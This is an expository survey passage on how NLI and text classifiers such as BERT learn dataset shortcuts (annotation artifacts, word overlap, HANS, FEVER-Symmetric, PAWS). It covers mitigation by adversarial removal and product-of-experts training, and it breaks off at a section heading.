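# Fine-tuning language models not to rely on dataset shortcuts: adversarial training, product of experts, reweighting and contrastive learning

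## What a dataset shortcut is and how reliance on it was discovered, 2018 to 2019

A dataset shortcut is a feature of a text that predicts the right label in a model's training data but not in general. If most sentence pairs containing the word "never" are labeled "contradiction", a classifier can label most of those pairs correctly by checking for "never". It will then score well on test data from the same source but fail where the word doesn't predict the label. In 2018 several groups found many such features in the standard language understanding datasets, and in 2019 researchers showed that the best models of the time relied on them. The term "shortcut learning" came slightly later, and *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) credits it to a 2020 paper by Geirhos and colleagues.

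The survey *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) lists several kinds of shortcut: single words associated with one label, overlap between two texts, the position of an answer in a passage, and writing style. Most research on training methods concerns the first two.

### Fine-tuning, cross-entropy and natural language inference

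The classifiers start as pretrained language models. BERT, which Google released in 2018, learned from a large body of text by filling in masked words. Fine-tuning continues the training on labelled examples of one task. The developer keeps the pretrained encoder, which turns a text into a vector (its representation), and adds a small classification head, which turns the vector into one score per label. A softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one.

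Training usually measures error with cross-entropy. The loss on an example is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.11 when p is 0.90, 1.10 when p is one third, and 3.00 when p is 0.05. Gradient descent averages the loss over a batch of examples and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the average. In terms of the scores, each example pushes the score of its correct label up by 1 − p and the score of each wrong label down by that label's current probability. An example whose correct label already has a probability of 0.90 therefore pushes that label's score up by only 0.10.

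Most of this research used natural language inference (NLI), a task in which the model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. For example, the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock" entails that at least three people are on the dock. It is neutral on whether she sells the sticks to support her family, and it contradicts the statement that she takes no money for them. The two most widely used datasets are SNLI and MNLI. SNLI, from Stanford, has about 550,000 pairs, with premises from photo captions. MNLI has a little over 400,000 pairs, with premises from fiction, letters, telephone speech and other genres.

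### How the labels leaked into the hypotheses

The premises of SNLI and MNLI come from existing text, but crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. For each premise, a worker wrote one sentence that was definitely true given the premise, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. People who do this for hundreds of premises settle into habits. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) identified these habits.

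To write entailed hypotheses, workers generalised, changing a dog to an animal, a guitar to an instrument, and exact numbers to "some" or "at least". For neutral hypotheses, they added something plausible that the premise did not settle, often an adjective or a purpose clause. For contradictions, they used negation, with words such as "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing", or said the people in the picture were sleeping, which rules out nearly any other activity. The word "cat" also signals contradiction in SNLI, probably because so many of the photos show dogs. The instructions may have encouraged some of these patterns. The worked example in the SNLI guidelines changed two running dogs to "animals outdoors" for entailment and had puppies running "to catch a stick" for neutral, and both strategies are common in the data.

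Hypothesis length also helps predict the label. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has 9 tokens (words and punctuation marks), while 60% of the entailed ones have 7 or fewer. One easy way to write an entailed hypothesis is to delete words from the premise. As a result, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

Gururangan and colleagues measured how well these habits predict the label by training a text classifier on the hypotheses alone. The classifier, fastText, used only single words and pairs of adjacent words. It labeled 67.0% of SNLI examples correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most frequent label. On MNLI, it got 53.9% right on test data from the training genres and 52.3% on other genres, compared with about 35% for the same baseline.

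Two other groups made the same discovery within weeks. Tsuchiya (2018), in *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data*, found it in SNLI with a simple classifier, Naive Bayes. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a neural network on only the hypotheses of ten datasets and reached 69.0% on SNLI and about 55% on MNLI. They found that all 52 occurrences of "Nobody" in SNLI, and 88% of those of "sleeping", are in contradictions. The network beat the majority baseline on six of the ten datasets, with the largest relative gains on SNLI and MNLI, the two for which people had been asked to write the hypotheses.

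However, a high hypothesis-only score does not always mean that a dataset is poorly made. On one of the ten datasets, whose hypotheses have the form "X was sentient", the network beat the best published result for models that read both sentences. This is partly because experts are sentient and campaigns are not, a fact about the world that is reasonable for a model to know.

### From a cue in the data to a cue in use

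A full NLI model, which reads both sentences, does not necessarily use a cue just because the dataset contains it. Gururangan and colleagues took a first step towards showing that models do use such cues. They split each test set into the examples that the hypothesis-only classifier got right ("Easy") and those it got wrong ("Hard"). The hard part of SNLI, usually called SNLI-hard, became a standard test. DIIN, one of the strongest NLI models of early 2018, got 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part. The gap suggests that DIIN relied on the cues, but the hard examples may also be harder for reasons unrelated to the cues. A subset defined by one classifier's mistakes also has regularities of its own. For example, removing every contradiction that contains the word "no" makes "no" a sign of the other two labels.

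McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a much more targeted test around three heuristics that a model might learn from MNLI. Under the lexical overlap heuristic, a premise entails any hypothesis made up entirely of its words. Under the subsequence heuristic, it entails any unbroken stretch of itself, and under the constituent heuristic, any complete phrase in its parse tree. Each heuristic is a special case of the one before it. Their challenge set, HANS, has 30 sentence templates with 1,000 examples each. The heuristics give the right answer for half of the examples and the wrong answer for the rest. For example, the lexical overlap heuristic wrongly predicts that "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The doctor paid the actor".

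A model that uses the heuristics will therefore answer "entailment" for every pair and get only the entailed half right. BERT did nearly this. It scored 84% on MNLI's test set, and on HANS it got 95 to 99% of the entailed pairs right. On the non-entailed pairs, where guessing would have given 50%, it scored 16% for lexical overlap, 4% for subsequences and 16% for constituents. When the subject and object were swapped ("The senators mentioned the artist", "The artist mentioned the senators"), it scored zero. Since half the pairs in HANS are entailed, an overall score near 50% means that a model has learned nothing beyond the shortcut.

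Three linguists averaged 97% on the test, which suggests that it is not simply too difficult. Crowd workers averaged only 76%, compared with 92% for the same population on MNLI, but they were about equally accurate on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed pairs (77%), so they were not following the heuristics.

BERT's failure on HANS seems to come mostly from the MNLI training data, rather than from a lack of grammatical ability. McCoy and colleagues doubted that BERT lacked the grammar, because earlier work had found it good at matching verbs with their subjects, which takes some grasp of who does what. When they retrained it on MNLI plus 30,000 new examples in the style of HANS, about 8% of the size of the original data, BERT got essentially all of HANS right and did no worse on MNLI. The improvement was narrower than it looks, though. When the extra data included non-entailed passives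 but no entailed ones, BERT got every entailed passive wrong, apparently because it had learned a new rule of thumb about passives.

More recent work tests more directly whether models use the cues that correlate with labels. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, had a language model edit a cue out of MNLI pairs while keeping the relation between the sentences, and then measured how far a classifier's prediction moved. Of ten cues that predict a label in MNLI, BERT used nine and RoBERTa, a later model of the same type with better pretraining, used six. The combination of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis has one of the strongest correlations with a label in the data, but it had no reliable effect on either model. The edits often remove several cues at once, so the measured effects are upper bounds for each cue. Still, the experiment confirms that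 models use overlap and negation as shortcuts, and it shows that a correlation in the dataset is not enough to establish that a model relies on a cue.

### The other test sets

Four more tests recur in the literature. Two of them, like HANS, consist of new examples on which the shortcut fails.

FEVER-Symmetric is a test set for fact verification, where a model reads a claim and a piece of evidence and decides whether the evidence supports or refutes the claim. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, found that BERT trained on the FEVER dataset reached 61.7% from the claims alone, against a 33.3% baseline. This was largely because workers had produced false claims by negation, so that 83% of the occurrences of "did not" are in refuted claims. To build the new test set, they took original pairs of claim and evidence and wrote a second pair for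 each, with the same label but a contrary fact. Combining each claim with the other pair's evidence gives two more pairs with the opposite label. Every claim then occurs once as supported and once as refuted, so its wording alone cannot predict the label. They obtained 956 pairs from 239 original ones.

PAWS tests whether paraphrase models rely on word overlap, as HANS does for inference models. The usual training set, Quora Question Pairs (QQP), asks whether two questions mean the same. Only about 1,000 of its 400,000 pairs have exactly the same words in a different order, and 80% of these are paraphrases. In *PAWS*, Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) swapped words automatically to get pairs such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York", then had people check the sentences and label the pairs. BERT fine-tuned on QQP scored 33% on the Quora part of PAWS, where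 answering "paraphrase" every time would have scored 31%. Adding 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data raised BERT's score to 85%. Later papers mostly use the 677 held-out Quora pairs.

The remaining two tests need no new examples, because they divide an existing test set into groups by label and shortcut feature and report accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, split MNLI into six groups by label and by whether the pair contains a negation word. The smallest group, entailment with negation, has 1,521 of their 206,175 training examples.

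CivilComments is a collection of online comments labeled toxic or non-toxic. The shortcut is the mention of a demographic identity, such as a religion, which is correlated with the toxic label in the training data. The version in *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark for shifts between training and test data, has 16 groups, one for each combination of eight identities and two labels.

The table shows how models with ordinary fine-tuning scored on each of the six tests when the tests were new, alongside their accuracy on data from the training source. For the worst-group tests, that accuracy is the average over all groups. The PAWS figures come from *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019), which used the 677-pair set.

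| Test | Model | Training source (%) | Test (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI-hard | DIIN | 86.5 | 72.7 | Gururangan and colleagues |
| HANS, non-entailed pairs | BERT | 84 | 4 to 16 | McCoy and colleagues |
| FEVER-Symmetric | BERT | 86.2 | 58.3 | Schuster and colleagues |
| PAWS | BERT | 91.3 | 32.2 | *Forgettable Examples* |
| MNLI, worst group | BERT | 82.5 | 65.7 | Sagawa and colleagues |
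| CivilComments, worst group | DistilBERT | 92.2 | 56.0 | *WILDS* |

Newer models, including instruction-tuned ones, still rely on shortcuts. In experiments by Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), RoBERTa scored 74.5% on HANS overall, compared with about 52% for BERT, but its 55.7% on the worst group of CivilComments was slightly below BERT's score. In *Shortcuts in the Tail*, Sun and Troitskii (2026) fine-tuned three instruction-tuned language models as classifiers, then deleted the minor components of the change that fine-tuning had made to the weights. On CivilComments, this shrank the accuracy gap due to the shortcut by up to a factor of five while lowering accuracy by less than two points, which suggests that fine-tuning had introduced much of the gap.

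### Why training favours the shortcut

Two training pairs, both in the style of HANS, show what happens inside the loss.

- **Pair A.** Premise: "The doctors met the lawyer and the judge." Hypothesis: "The doctors met the lawyer." Label: entailment.
- **Pair B.** Premise: "The doctor visited the lawyer." Hypothesis: "The lawyer visited the doctor." Label: neutral.

In both pairs, every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. A model that uses only word overlap therefore gives both pairs the same probabilities, for example 0.90 for entailment, 0.05 for neutral and 0.05 for contradiction. Its prediction is right for pair A, a shortcut-consistent example, and wrong for pair B, a shortcut-conflicting one.

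Suppose the main model, at the start of fine-tuning, gives each label a probability of one third. Pair A pushes the score for entailment up by 1 − 1/3, or 0.67, and the other two scores down by 0.33 each. Pair B pushes the score for neutral up and the other two down by the same amounts. Plain cross-entropy gives pair B no extra weight, even though it is more instructive. The push depends only on the probability the main model gives to the right label, which is so far the same for both pairs.

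The outcome depends on how many pairs of each kind the training data contains. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 pairs in MNLI with full overlap and the label entailment, and 261 with full overlap and another label, a ratio of about eight to one. Eight pairs like A each push the weight between the overlap feature and the entailment score up by 0.67, and one pair like B pushes it down by 0.33, for a net push of 5. The same nine pairs give a net push of −2 for neutral and −3 for contradiction. The model therefore learns from the first steps of training to predict entailment when it sees overlap. The average loss over the nine pairs falls from 1.10 for the undecided model to 0.43 for the overlap-only model, although the loss on pair B rises to 3.00. The overlap-only model's probability of 0.90 for entailment is also close to the best choice for a model with no other information, which is entailment's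 actual share of such pairs, eight ninths.

Word order would separate A from B perfectly, but the model does not learn it, partly because networks usually learn simple features first, which is known as simplicity bias. Du and colleagues describe reading-comprehension models that learned the shortcut within the first few training iterations, which affected what they learned afterwards. According to *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), experiments have found networks that prefer easy features even when harder ones predict better. Researchers disagree about where this preference comes from. Some attribute it to gradient descent or the architecture in general, while others find it in networks with random weights, before any training.

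Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) give a more principled account in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*. They treat learning as compression, in which the learner minimizes the combined length of a description of its rule and a description of the labels the rule fails to predict. A complicated rule shortens the total description only when there is enough data for the savings on labels to exceed the extra length of the rule. On this view, a few hundred exceptions in a dataset of MNLI's size may be too few for a rule about word order to shorten the total.

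Once the model has learned the shortcut, however, the pushes are no longer equal. Pair A, at 0.90, pushes with 0.10, and pair B, at 0.05, pushes with 0.95. One pair like B then outweighs eight like A, so the rest of training should focus on word order. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) argues that in sufficiently capable models this late shift can be strong enough to overcome the simplicity bias.

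The exceptions in the training data mostly did not correct BERT's reliance on the shortcut, for at least two likely reasons. First, a second shortcut may cover about half of the exceptions, since 133 of the 261 in MNLI have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis. Second, a large network can memorise the rest. The BERT model of Sagawa and colleagues classified at least 99.9% of the training examples correctly even in its worst group, but only 65.7% of that group's test examples. By then the training loss was close to zero on all groups, so further training could correct very little.

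Later methods intervene at different points in this process. Adversarial training changes the representation, product of experts changes the prediction being fitted, reweighting changes how much each example counts, and contrastive learning changes which examples the model compares.

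## Adversarial training: making the shortcut unreadable in the representation, from 2018

The classification head of a fine-tuned model receives only the vector that the encoder produces, so it cannot rely on a shortcut that the vector does not encode. Adversarial training tries to remove the shortcut from the vector. It adds a second classifier, the adversary, which uses the vector to predict something that the vector should not reveal. Training then updates the encoder to make the adversary's predictions worse.

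The method came to NLI from research on fairness. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, used it to hide the race, gender or age of a tweet's author from classifiers for unrelated tasks such as sentiment. Their training tweets were labeled with these attributes, but NLI datasets do not label which hypotheses give the answer away. Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019), in *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference*, therefore had the adversary predict the NLI label from the hypothesis alone. The hypothesis alone should not determine the label, so if the adversary succeeds, it must be using cues such as the word "Nobody" in "Nobody is doing tricks".

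### The objective and the gradient reversal layer

The NLI experiments used InferSent, a model from before BERT that encodes the premise and the hypothesis separately. It reads each sentence with an LSTM, a network that processes words one after another. The head receives both sentence vectors, along with their difference and their element-wise product, and predicts the label. The adversary receives only the hypothesis vector and predicts the same label. Write E for the encoder, C for the head, A for the adversary, L for cross-entropy, and P, H and y for premise, hypothesis and label. Training then looks for

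min over E and C, max over A, of Σ [ L(C(E(P), E(H)), y) − λ · L(A(E(H)), y) ]

where the sum runs over the training examples. The adversary maximises this expression by making its own loss small. The encoder and the head minimise it, which requires a low loss for the main model and a high loss for the adversary. The constant λ sets how much the adversary's loss counts.

A gradient reversal layer, which Ganin and Lempitsky introduced in 2015, lets a developer train the encoder and the adversary in one pass instead of in turns. The layer sits between the two and has no weights of its own.

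1. On the forward pass, the layer is the identity. The adversary receives the hypothesis vector unchanged and computes its loss.
2. On the backward pass, the gradient of that loss first reaches the adversary's weights, which change in the usual way, so the adversary gets better.
3. The gradient then reaches the reversal layer, which multiplies it by −λ.
4. The encoder adds this reversed gradient to the ordinary gradient from the main loss and takes one step. The step helps the main model and hurts the adversary.

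Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, arrive at the same objective from another direction. Suppose a model had to predict the premise from the hypothesis and the label. A giveaway word in the hypothesis would be no help with that. By Bayes' rule,

log p(P | H, y) = log p(y | P, H) + log p(P | H) − log p(y | H).

If the middle term is constant, dropping it leaves the main model's log probability minus that of a hypothesis-only classifier, which is the adversarial objective with λ = 1. The term is constant only if premises and hypotheses are independent when the label is ignored. This is a strong assumption for SNLI, because workers wrote each hypothesis about its own premise.

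The first test of the method was an artificial task in which the premise entails the hypothesis if both start with the same letter. In training, every entailed hypothesis also ended in the letter "c". The ordinary model learned to rely on the "c" and scored 50% on test data without it. With a strong enough adversary, the model scored 100%.

### Which examples move the encoder

The calculation for pairs A and B shows a weakness in this procedure. An adversary that reads only hypotheses cannot detect word overlap, because overlap is a relation between two sentences. If the adversary also receives the overlap feature and has learned the shortcut, it gives both pairs a probability of 0.90 for entailment and 0.05 for each of the other labels.

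With λ = 1, the reversal layer flips the direction of the usual gradient on the correct label's score but keeps its size, which is one minus the label's probability. That size is 1 − 0.90 = 0.10 for pair A, whose label is entailment, and 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 for pair B, whose label is neutral. The example that the adversary predicts best therefore changes the encoder least. For a pair without any shortcut, to which the adversary gives each label a probability of one third, the size would be 0.67.

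The reversed gradient can also push in the wrong direction. On pair B, it raises the adversary's score for entailment by 0.90, which strengthens the prediction that the shortcut suggests. Eight pairs like A lower that score by 0.80 in total, so at MNLI's ratio of about eight to one, the pushes nearly cancel. They would cancel completely if the adversary's probability for entailment were exactly eight ninths. Raising λ doesn't help, because it multiplies every push by the same factor.

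In *HypoNLI*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) weighted training examples differently for the adversary and the main model. They collected phrases that predict a label in the training data, such as "There are no" for contradiction in MNLI. They gave examples with such phrases five times the weight in the adversary's loss, and examples without them five times the weight in the main model's loss. They did this because an adversary that treats all examples alike seems to disturb the encoding of hypotheses without shortcuts.

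They took two parts from the SNLI test set: an easy part, where all the phrases point to the correct label, and a hard part, where they all point to a wrong one. InferSent scored 97.2% on the easy part and 58.9% on the hard part. With a plain adversary, it scored 92.5% and 59.9%, so the gap narrowed almost entirely because the model did worse on easy examples. The extra weights raised the hard score to 63.3%, and adjusting them during training raised it to 67.3%, but with the easy score down to 78.2%. Much of the improvement on hard examples may be due to the weights rather than the adversary. Reweighting the main model without an adversary gave 61.7% on the hard part and lowered accuracy on the whole test set by only 0.4 points, compared with 2.3 points for the adversary with fixed weights.

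### What the adversary leaves behind

In experiments by Belinkov and colleagues, an adversary lowered InferSent's accuracy on the ordinary SNLI test set only slightly, from 84.22% to 83.56%. They also tried a variant without a separate adversary. For a fraction of the training pairs, they replaced the premise with one from another pair and kept the label. A correct prediction on such a pair presumably comes from the hypothesis alone, so they reversed the gradient that flows into the hypothesis encoder. This lowered accuracy to 78.30%. One flaw is that a neutral pair may well stay neutral when its premise changes, in which case training penalises a correct answer.

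Neither version improved accuracy on SNLI-hard. The score was 68.02% with standard training, 66.27% with the adversary and 55.60% with swapped premises.

To test whether the cues had left the representation, they froze the encoder and trained a new classifier on the hypothesis vectors. It did nearly as well as a hypothesis-only model trained from scratch, so the adversary had removed little. This may be partly because the word vectors were pretrained and stayed fixed during adversarial training. Even with a randomly initialized encoder, a classifier reached 63.26% accuracy, compared with 34.28% for always choosing the most frequent label.

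Training with swapped premises reduced reliance on the shortcut more than the adversary did, but only at settings that also hurt the main task. In one such setting, the measured association between a giveaway word in the hypothesis and the model's answering "contradiction" fell by 53% for "sleeping" and 43% for "Nobody", compared with 16% and 14% for the adversary.

Elazar and Goldberg had already found the same problem under stricter conditions. In one experiment, their adversary guessed the race of a tweet's author with 49.0% accuracy, where chance was 50%, but a new classifier with the same architecture, training data and test data reached 56.0%. This compared with 64.5% when the encoder had been trained without an adversary. On tweets that the encoder had not seen in training, the figure was 59.7%.

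An adversary at chance accuracy shows only that its current weights can't extract the information. The encoder keeps changing during training, so the adversary is always fitted to an outdated representation. A classifier trained afterwards has a fixed target, so it can recover information the adversary missed. Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries, larger values of λ and several adversaries at once. Using five adversaries lowered the later classifier's accuracy to 54.8%, but with ten, the model no longer learned the main task.

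Stacey, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training*, adopted the idea of using several adversaries for NLI. Their objective weights the main loss by 1 − λ and the adversaries' average loss by λ. After training on SNLI, they froze the encoder, trained 20 new linear classifiers on the hypothesis vectors and reported the accuracy of the best one, which the table gives in percent. Lower accuracy means that less of the shortcut is recoverable, and always predicting the most frequent label would give about 34%.

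| Adversaries in training | 256-dimensional vector | 512-dimensional vector | 1,024-dimensional vector | 2,048-dimensional vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 65 | 66 | 66 |
| One | 44 | 52 | 58 | 62 |
| Five | 42 | 45 | 53 | 58 |
| Ten | 43 | 44 | 52 | 57 |
| Twenty | 44 | 44 | 52 | 53 |

A single adversary removes less from a longer vector. This helps explain the earlier failure, since InferSent's standard vector has 2,048 dimensions. Using more adversaries helped at that size, but 53% is still far above 34%.

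The result also depends on the kind of classifier used to detect the shortcut. After training against ten linear adversaries at 2,048 dimensions, a new linear classifier reached 56%, but a small non-linear network reached 66%, the same as a linear classifier without adversarial training. At 512 dimensions, the linear classifier reached 44% and the non-linear network again reached 66%. Training against non-linear adversaries lowered the non-linear network's score only to 62% at 2,048 dimensions and 60% at 512. The linear adversaries had apparently made the shortcut harder to read without removing it, which offers little protection if the main model's head is non-linear.

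### Transfer to other datasets

A shortcut in SNLI may not exist in another dataset, so a model that has stopped using it should do better elsewhere. Belinkov and colleagues trained InferSent on SNLI and tested it on 12 other test sets. The adversary improved accuracy on nine of them, mostly by less than two points. They chose the adversary's strength separately for each target dataset, using labelled examples from it, which a developer can't do without knowing the target in advance.

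The pattern of gains suggests that the method acts on SNLI's particular cues. The gain was about 1.5 points on MNLI, which shares many of those cues, and 6.5 points on SPR, a dataset about the roles of participants in an event. SPR's cues seem to differ from SNLI's, because a hypothesis-only model trained on SNLI does more than 50 points worse on SPR than one trained on SPR itself. A stronger adversary raised accuracy on SICK, a dataset of sentence pairs, by 11 points, but from a starting point of 25.6%, which is below random guessing among three labels.

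Stacey and colleagues repeated the comparison with 20 adversaries and added product of experts, which trains the main model together with a bias-only model. Averaged over SNLI and 12 other test sets, the gain over standard training was 2.5 points for 20 adversaries, 1.6 for one adversary and 1.2 for product of experts.

Two datasets account for most of this lead. The 20 adversaries gained 13.5 points on SPR and 12.2 on FN+, which tests paraphrases, and the baseline had scored only 30% and 38% on them. Without these two datasets, the average gains are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5 points, too close to rank the methods. On SNLI-hard, product of experts was clearly ahead, gaining 4.2 points against 1.7 for the 20 adversaries. But it lost 3.9 points on the full SNLI test set, where the adversaries gained 0.8.

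### Adversaries on pretrained transformers

All of these NLI results come from LSTM encoders, which were already weak models by 2020. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on SNLI without an adversary, the models scored 71.2% and 75.8% on their hard examples, compared with 67.3% for their best adversarially trained InferSent. Switching to a better pretrained model raised scores on the hard examples more than adversarial training did.

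The method also does not carry over directly to BERT, which normally takes the premise and hypothesis as one input. Every layer mixes information from both, so there is no separate hypothesis vector for an adversary to use. An adversary that predicted the label from the joint vector would be doing the main task, and reversing its gradient would work against the whole main model. For a related reason, Liu and colleagues restricted their adversary to models with separate sentence vectors.

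Two later studies of pretrained transformers avoid the difficulty by having the adversary predict something other than the label. In *MABR*, Yin, Wang and Ling (2025) fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa to classify the sentiment of tweets, where the unwanted feature is the author's dialect, and the occupation described in a biography, where it is gender. The method needs no labels for these features. At every layer of the encoder, a small detector predicts whether the main model will classify an example correctly, without being told the task. The reasoning is that if one layer's output is enough to predict this, the example probably contains a simple cue. The method marks such examples as biased, along with those the main model gets wrong. A second classifier at each layer then tries to tell marked examples from unmarked ones, and a gradient reversal layer trains the encoder to make them harder to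 distinguish.

Yin and colleagues measured the gap between the two demographic groups in how often the model recognises each class. On sentiment, the method reduced BERT's gap from 0.243 to 0.137 and its accuracy from 77.1% to 76.6%. On occupations, it reduced the gap from 0.135 to 0.101 and accuracy from 86.9% to 85.7%. Detection at several layers mattered most on occupations, where the gap fell only to 0.128 without it. The adversary seems to have contributed something that reweighting did not, since the sentiment gap was 0.168 when they kept the detectors but, instead of training against them, gave the marked examples extra weight.

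It is less clear whether adversarial training removed the cues from the representation. The detectors for BERT were more than 79% accurate before the training and still more than 76% accurate after it. Both figures are hard to interpret, because a detector that always predicted success would be about 77% accurate if the main model is right that often.

Lepekhin, Sharoff and Makarov (2026), in *Adversarial Training and Contrastive Loss*, trained a multilingual BERT to predict the star rating of Amazon reviews, with an adversary that predicts the product category. In each run, 75% of the training reviews came from one category and 25% from another, and the model was tested on categories that were rare or absent in training. The adversary improved agreement with the true ratings for 15 of 24 categories. It worked best at a weight of about 0.05, and results got worse above 0.5.

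The improvement was statistically significant when 67%, 70% or 80% of the training reviews came from one category, but not at 90% and above. Lepekhin and colleagues suspect that, with data this lopsided, the adversary learns to predict the dominant category every time, so the encoder gets no useful training signal from it. If they are right, the method fails on the most lopsided data, where it is needed most.

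Neither study covers NLI. They show that adversaries can reduce a transformer's dependence on topic or demographic cues, with moderate drawbacks, but they do not show whether the same approach would reduce BERT's reliance on word overlap.

### The other meaning of adversarial training

The term "adversarial training" also refers to a different family of methods, which train a model on inputs altered to raise its loss. There is no second classifier. The objective is

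min over θ of Σ max over δ of L(f(x + δ), y), with δ no larger than a small bound,

where f is the model with weights θ, x is the embedded text and δ is a change to the embeddings. FreeLB, a method from 2019, finds δ with a few steps of gradient ascent and trains the model to give the original label anyway. SMART, from the same year, penalises the model when its output changes under such a perturbation. Other methods change the words themselves. A masked language model proposes replacements that fit the context, and a search keeps those that hurt the classifier most.

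There is little direct evidence that this reduces reliance on dataset shortcuts, and the pairs above give a reason to doubt it. A tiny change to the embeddings of "doctor" and "lawyer" leaves the overlap in pair B almost unchanged. A model that uses only overlap would give nearly the same answer before and after, so it already has the stability these methods train for. Replacing words does change the overlap. Changing "lawyer" to "attorney" in the hypothesis of pair A gives the model an example of entailment without full overlap. But the model's error is on pair B, which has full overlap without entailment, and a replacement that preserves the label of pair A never produces such an example.

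Using logical rules to search for adversarial examples addresses the shortcut problem more directly. Stacey and colleagues describe 2018 work by Minervini and Riedel, who looked for inputs on which an NLI model breaks rules such as the symmetry of contradiction, and trained on them. Swapping the two sentences of a contradiction moves a word like "nobody" from the hypothesis to the premise, where a hypothesis-only cue no longer helps. But Belinkov and colleagues caution that training on adversarial examples may not carry over to new types of examples. For example, after McCoy and colleagues retrained BERT on HANS-style pairs, it got every entailed passive wrong.

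The two meanings may also overlap in practice. Stacey and colleagues point out that the earlier gains from gradient reversal could have come from the disturbance it adds to training rather than from removing the shortcut. They reply that training with more adversaries removed more of the shortcut and also improved transfer. But when SPR and FN+ are left out, transfer differs by only about 0.2 points between one adversary and 20.

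### Does the task need the feature that training removes?

One objection to adversarial training is that hiding a shortcut feature from the head must reduce accuracy, because such features often carry meaning too. In SNLI, for example, "nobody" strongly predicts the label, but it is also a negation, and a model cannot do inference if it cannot detect whether a hypothesis is negated.

Lower in-distribution accuracy alone does not show that adversarial training removes information the task needs, because a model that gives up a shortcut also loses the correct answers the shortcut gave it. Belinkov and colleagues accept this loss and add that some biases may be worth keeping when the test data comes from the same source as the training data. Accuracy on hard examples is more informative, because it should rise if training removes only the shortcut and fall if training removes information the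 task needs. The table gives the change from standard training, in percentage points, for models trained on SNLI. Liu and colleagues used their own hard examples, and the other two groups used SNLI-hard.

| Method | All test examples | Hard examples | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adversary | −0.7 | −1.8 | Belinkov and colleagues |
| Swapped premises | −5.9 | −12.4 | Belinkov and colleagues |
| One adversary, stronger settings | −1.8 | −4.2 | Belinkov and colleagues |
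| Adversary | −2.9 | +1.0 | Liu and colleagues |
| Adversary with adjusted weights | −3.6 | +8.4 | Liu and colleagues |
| One adversary | +0.2 | +1.2 | Stacey and colleagues |
| 20 adversaries | +0.8 | +1.7 | Stacey and colleagues |

The first three rows support the objection, since accuracy fell more on the hard examples than overall. Belinkov and colleagues suggest that SNLI-hard may still contain cues, or that the hypothesis vector may have lost information in general. They lean towards the first explanation because of the giveaway words, but that effect appeared in only one of the settings they report.

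The accuracy gains on both sets in the last two rows may not refute the objection, because a non-linear classifier could still recover the shortcut after training against ten linear adversaries. The main model may have lost no accuracy because the information was still there. When Stacey and colleagues used a single adversary and a λ of 0.9 or more, less of the shortcut was recoverable and overall accuracy dropped sharply. They concluded that the training was also removing useful information about the hypothesis. With 20 adversaries, accuracy held up even at the largest λ, so the loss is not inevitable, at least when success means hiding the shortcut from a linear classifier.

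The small accuracy losses in MABR are limited evidence against the objection. Yin and colleagues stopped training before accuracy fell below 98% of its maximum, which capped the loss. Dialect and gender are also of little use for the tasks, much like the letter "c" in the artificial task.

Word overlap is a harder case, and none of these experiments tried to remove it. To recognize that "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctor", a model has to detect that both sentences mention the same two people but swap their roles. A representation that hid which words the sentences share would make pair B harder to solve. For a feature like this, it makes more sense to leave the information in the representation and reduce how much relying on it lowers the main model's training loss, as product of experts does.

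## Product of experts with a known shortcut, 2019

In product of experts, a separate bias-only model predicts labels from the shortcut during training, and the loss is computed on the combined prediction of this model and the main model. Repeating the bias-only model's predictions does little to lower the loss, so the main model has to learn something else to lower it.

*Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) and *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019) proposed this method at about the same time. Both versions require the developer to know the shortcut in advance. The name "product of experts" comes from Geoffrey Hinton's earlier work on combining simple probability models by multiplying them.

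### Training in two stages

1. The developer trains the bias-only model on the ordinary training set, but gives it only an input that reveals the shortcut and little else. For cues in the hypothesis, it can be a BERT that never sees the premise. For word overlap, it can be a linear classifier with features such as the share of hypothesis words that occur in the premise. The developer then freezes its weights.
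2. The main model reads the whole example. Training combines its probabilities p with the bias-only model's probabilities b into a third distribution,

q = softmax(log p + log b),

and the loss is −log q(y), where y is the correct label. Only the main model's weights change.

At test time, the developer discards the bias-only model and uses p alone.

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so q(k) is p(k) · b(k) divided by the sum of these products over all labels. A label gets a high combined probability only if neither model rules it out. He and colleagues describe the method as adding the two models' raw scores before the softmax, which gives the same result. The bias-only model supplies part of each score, and the main model fits the residual, which is the part still missing.

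### The derivation from conditional independence

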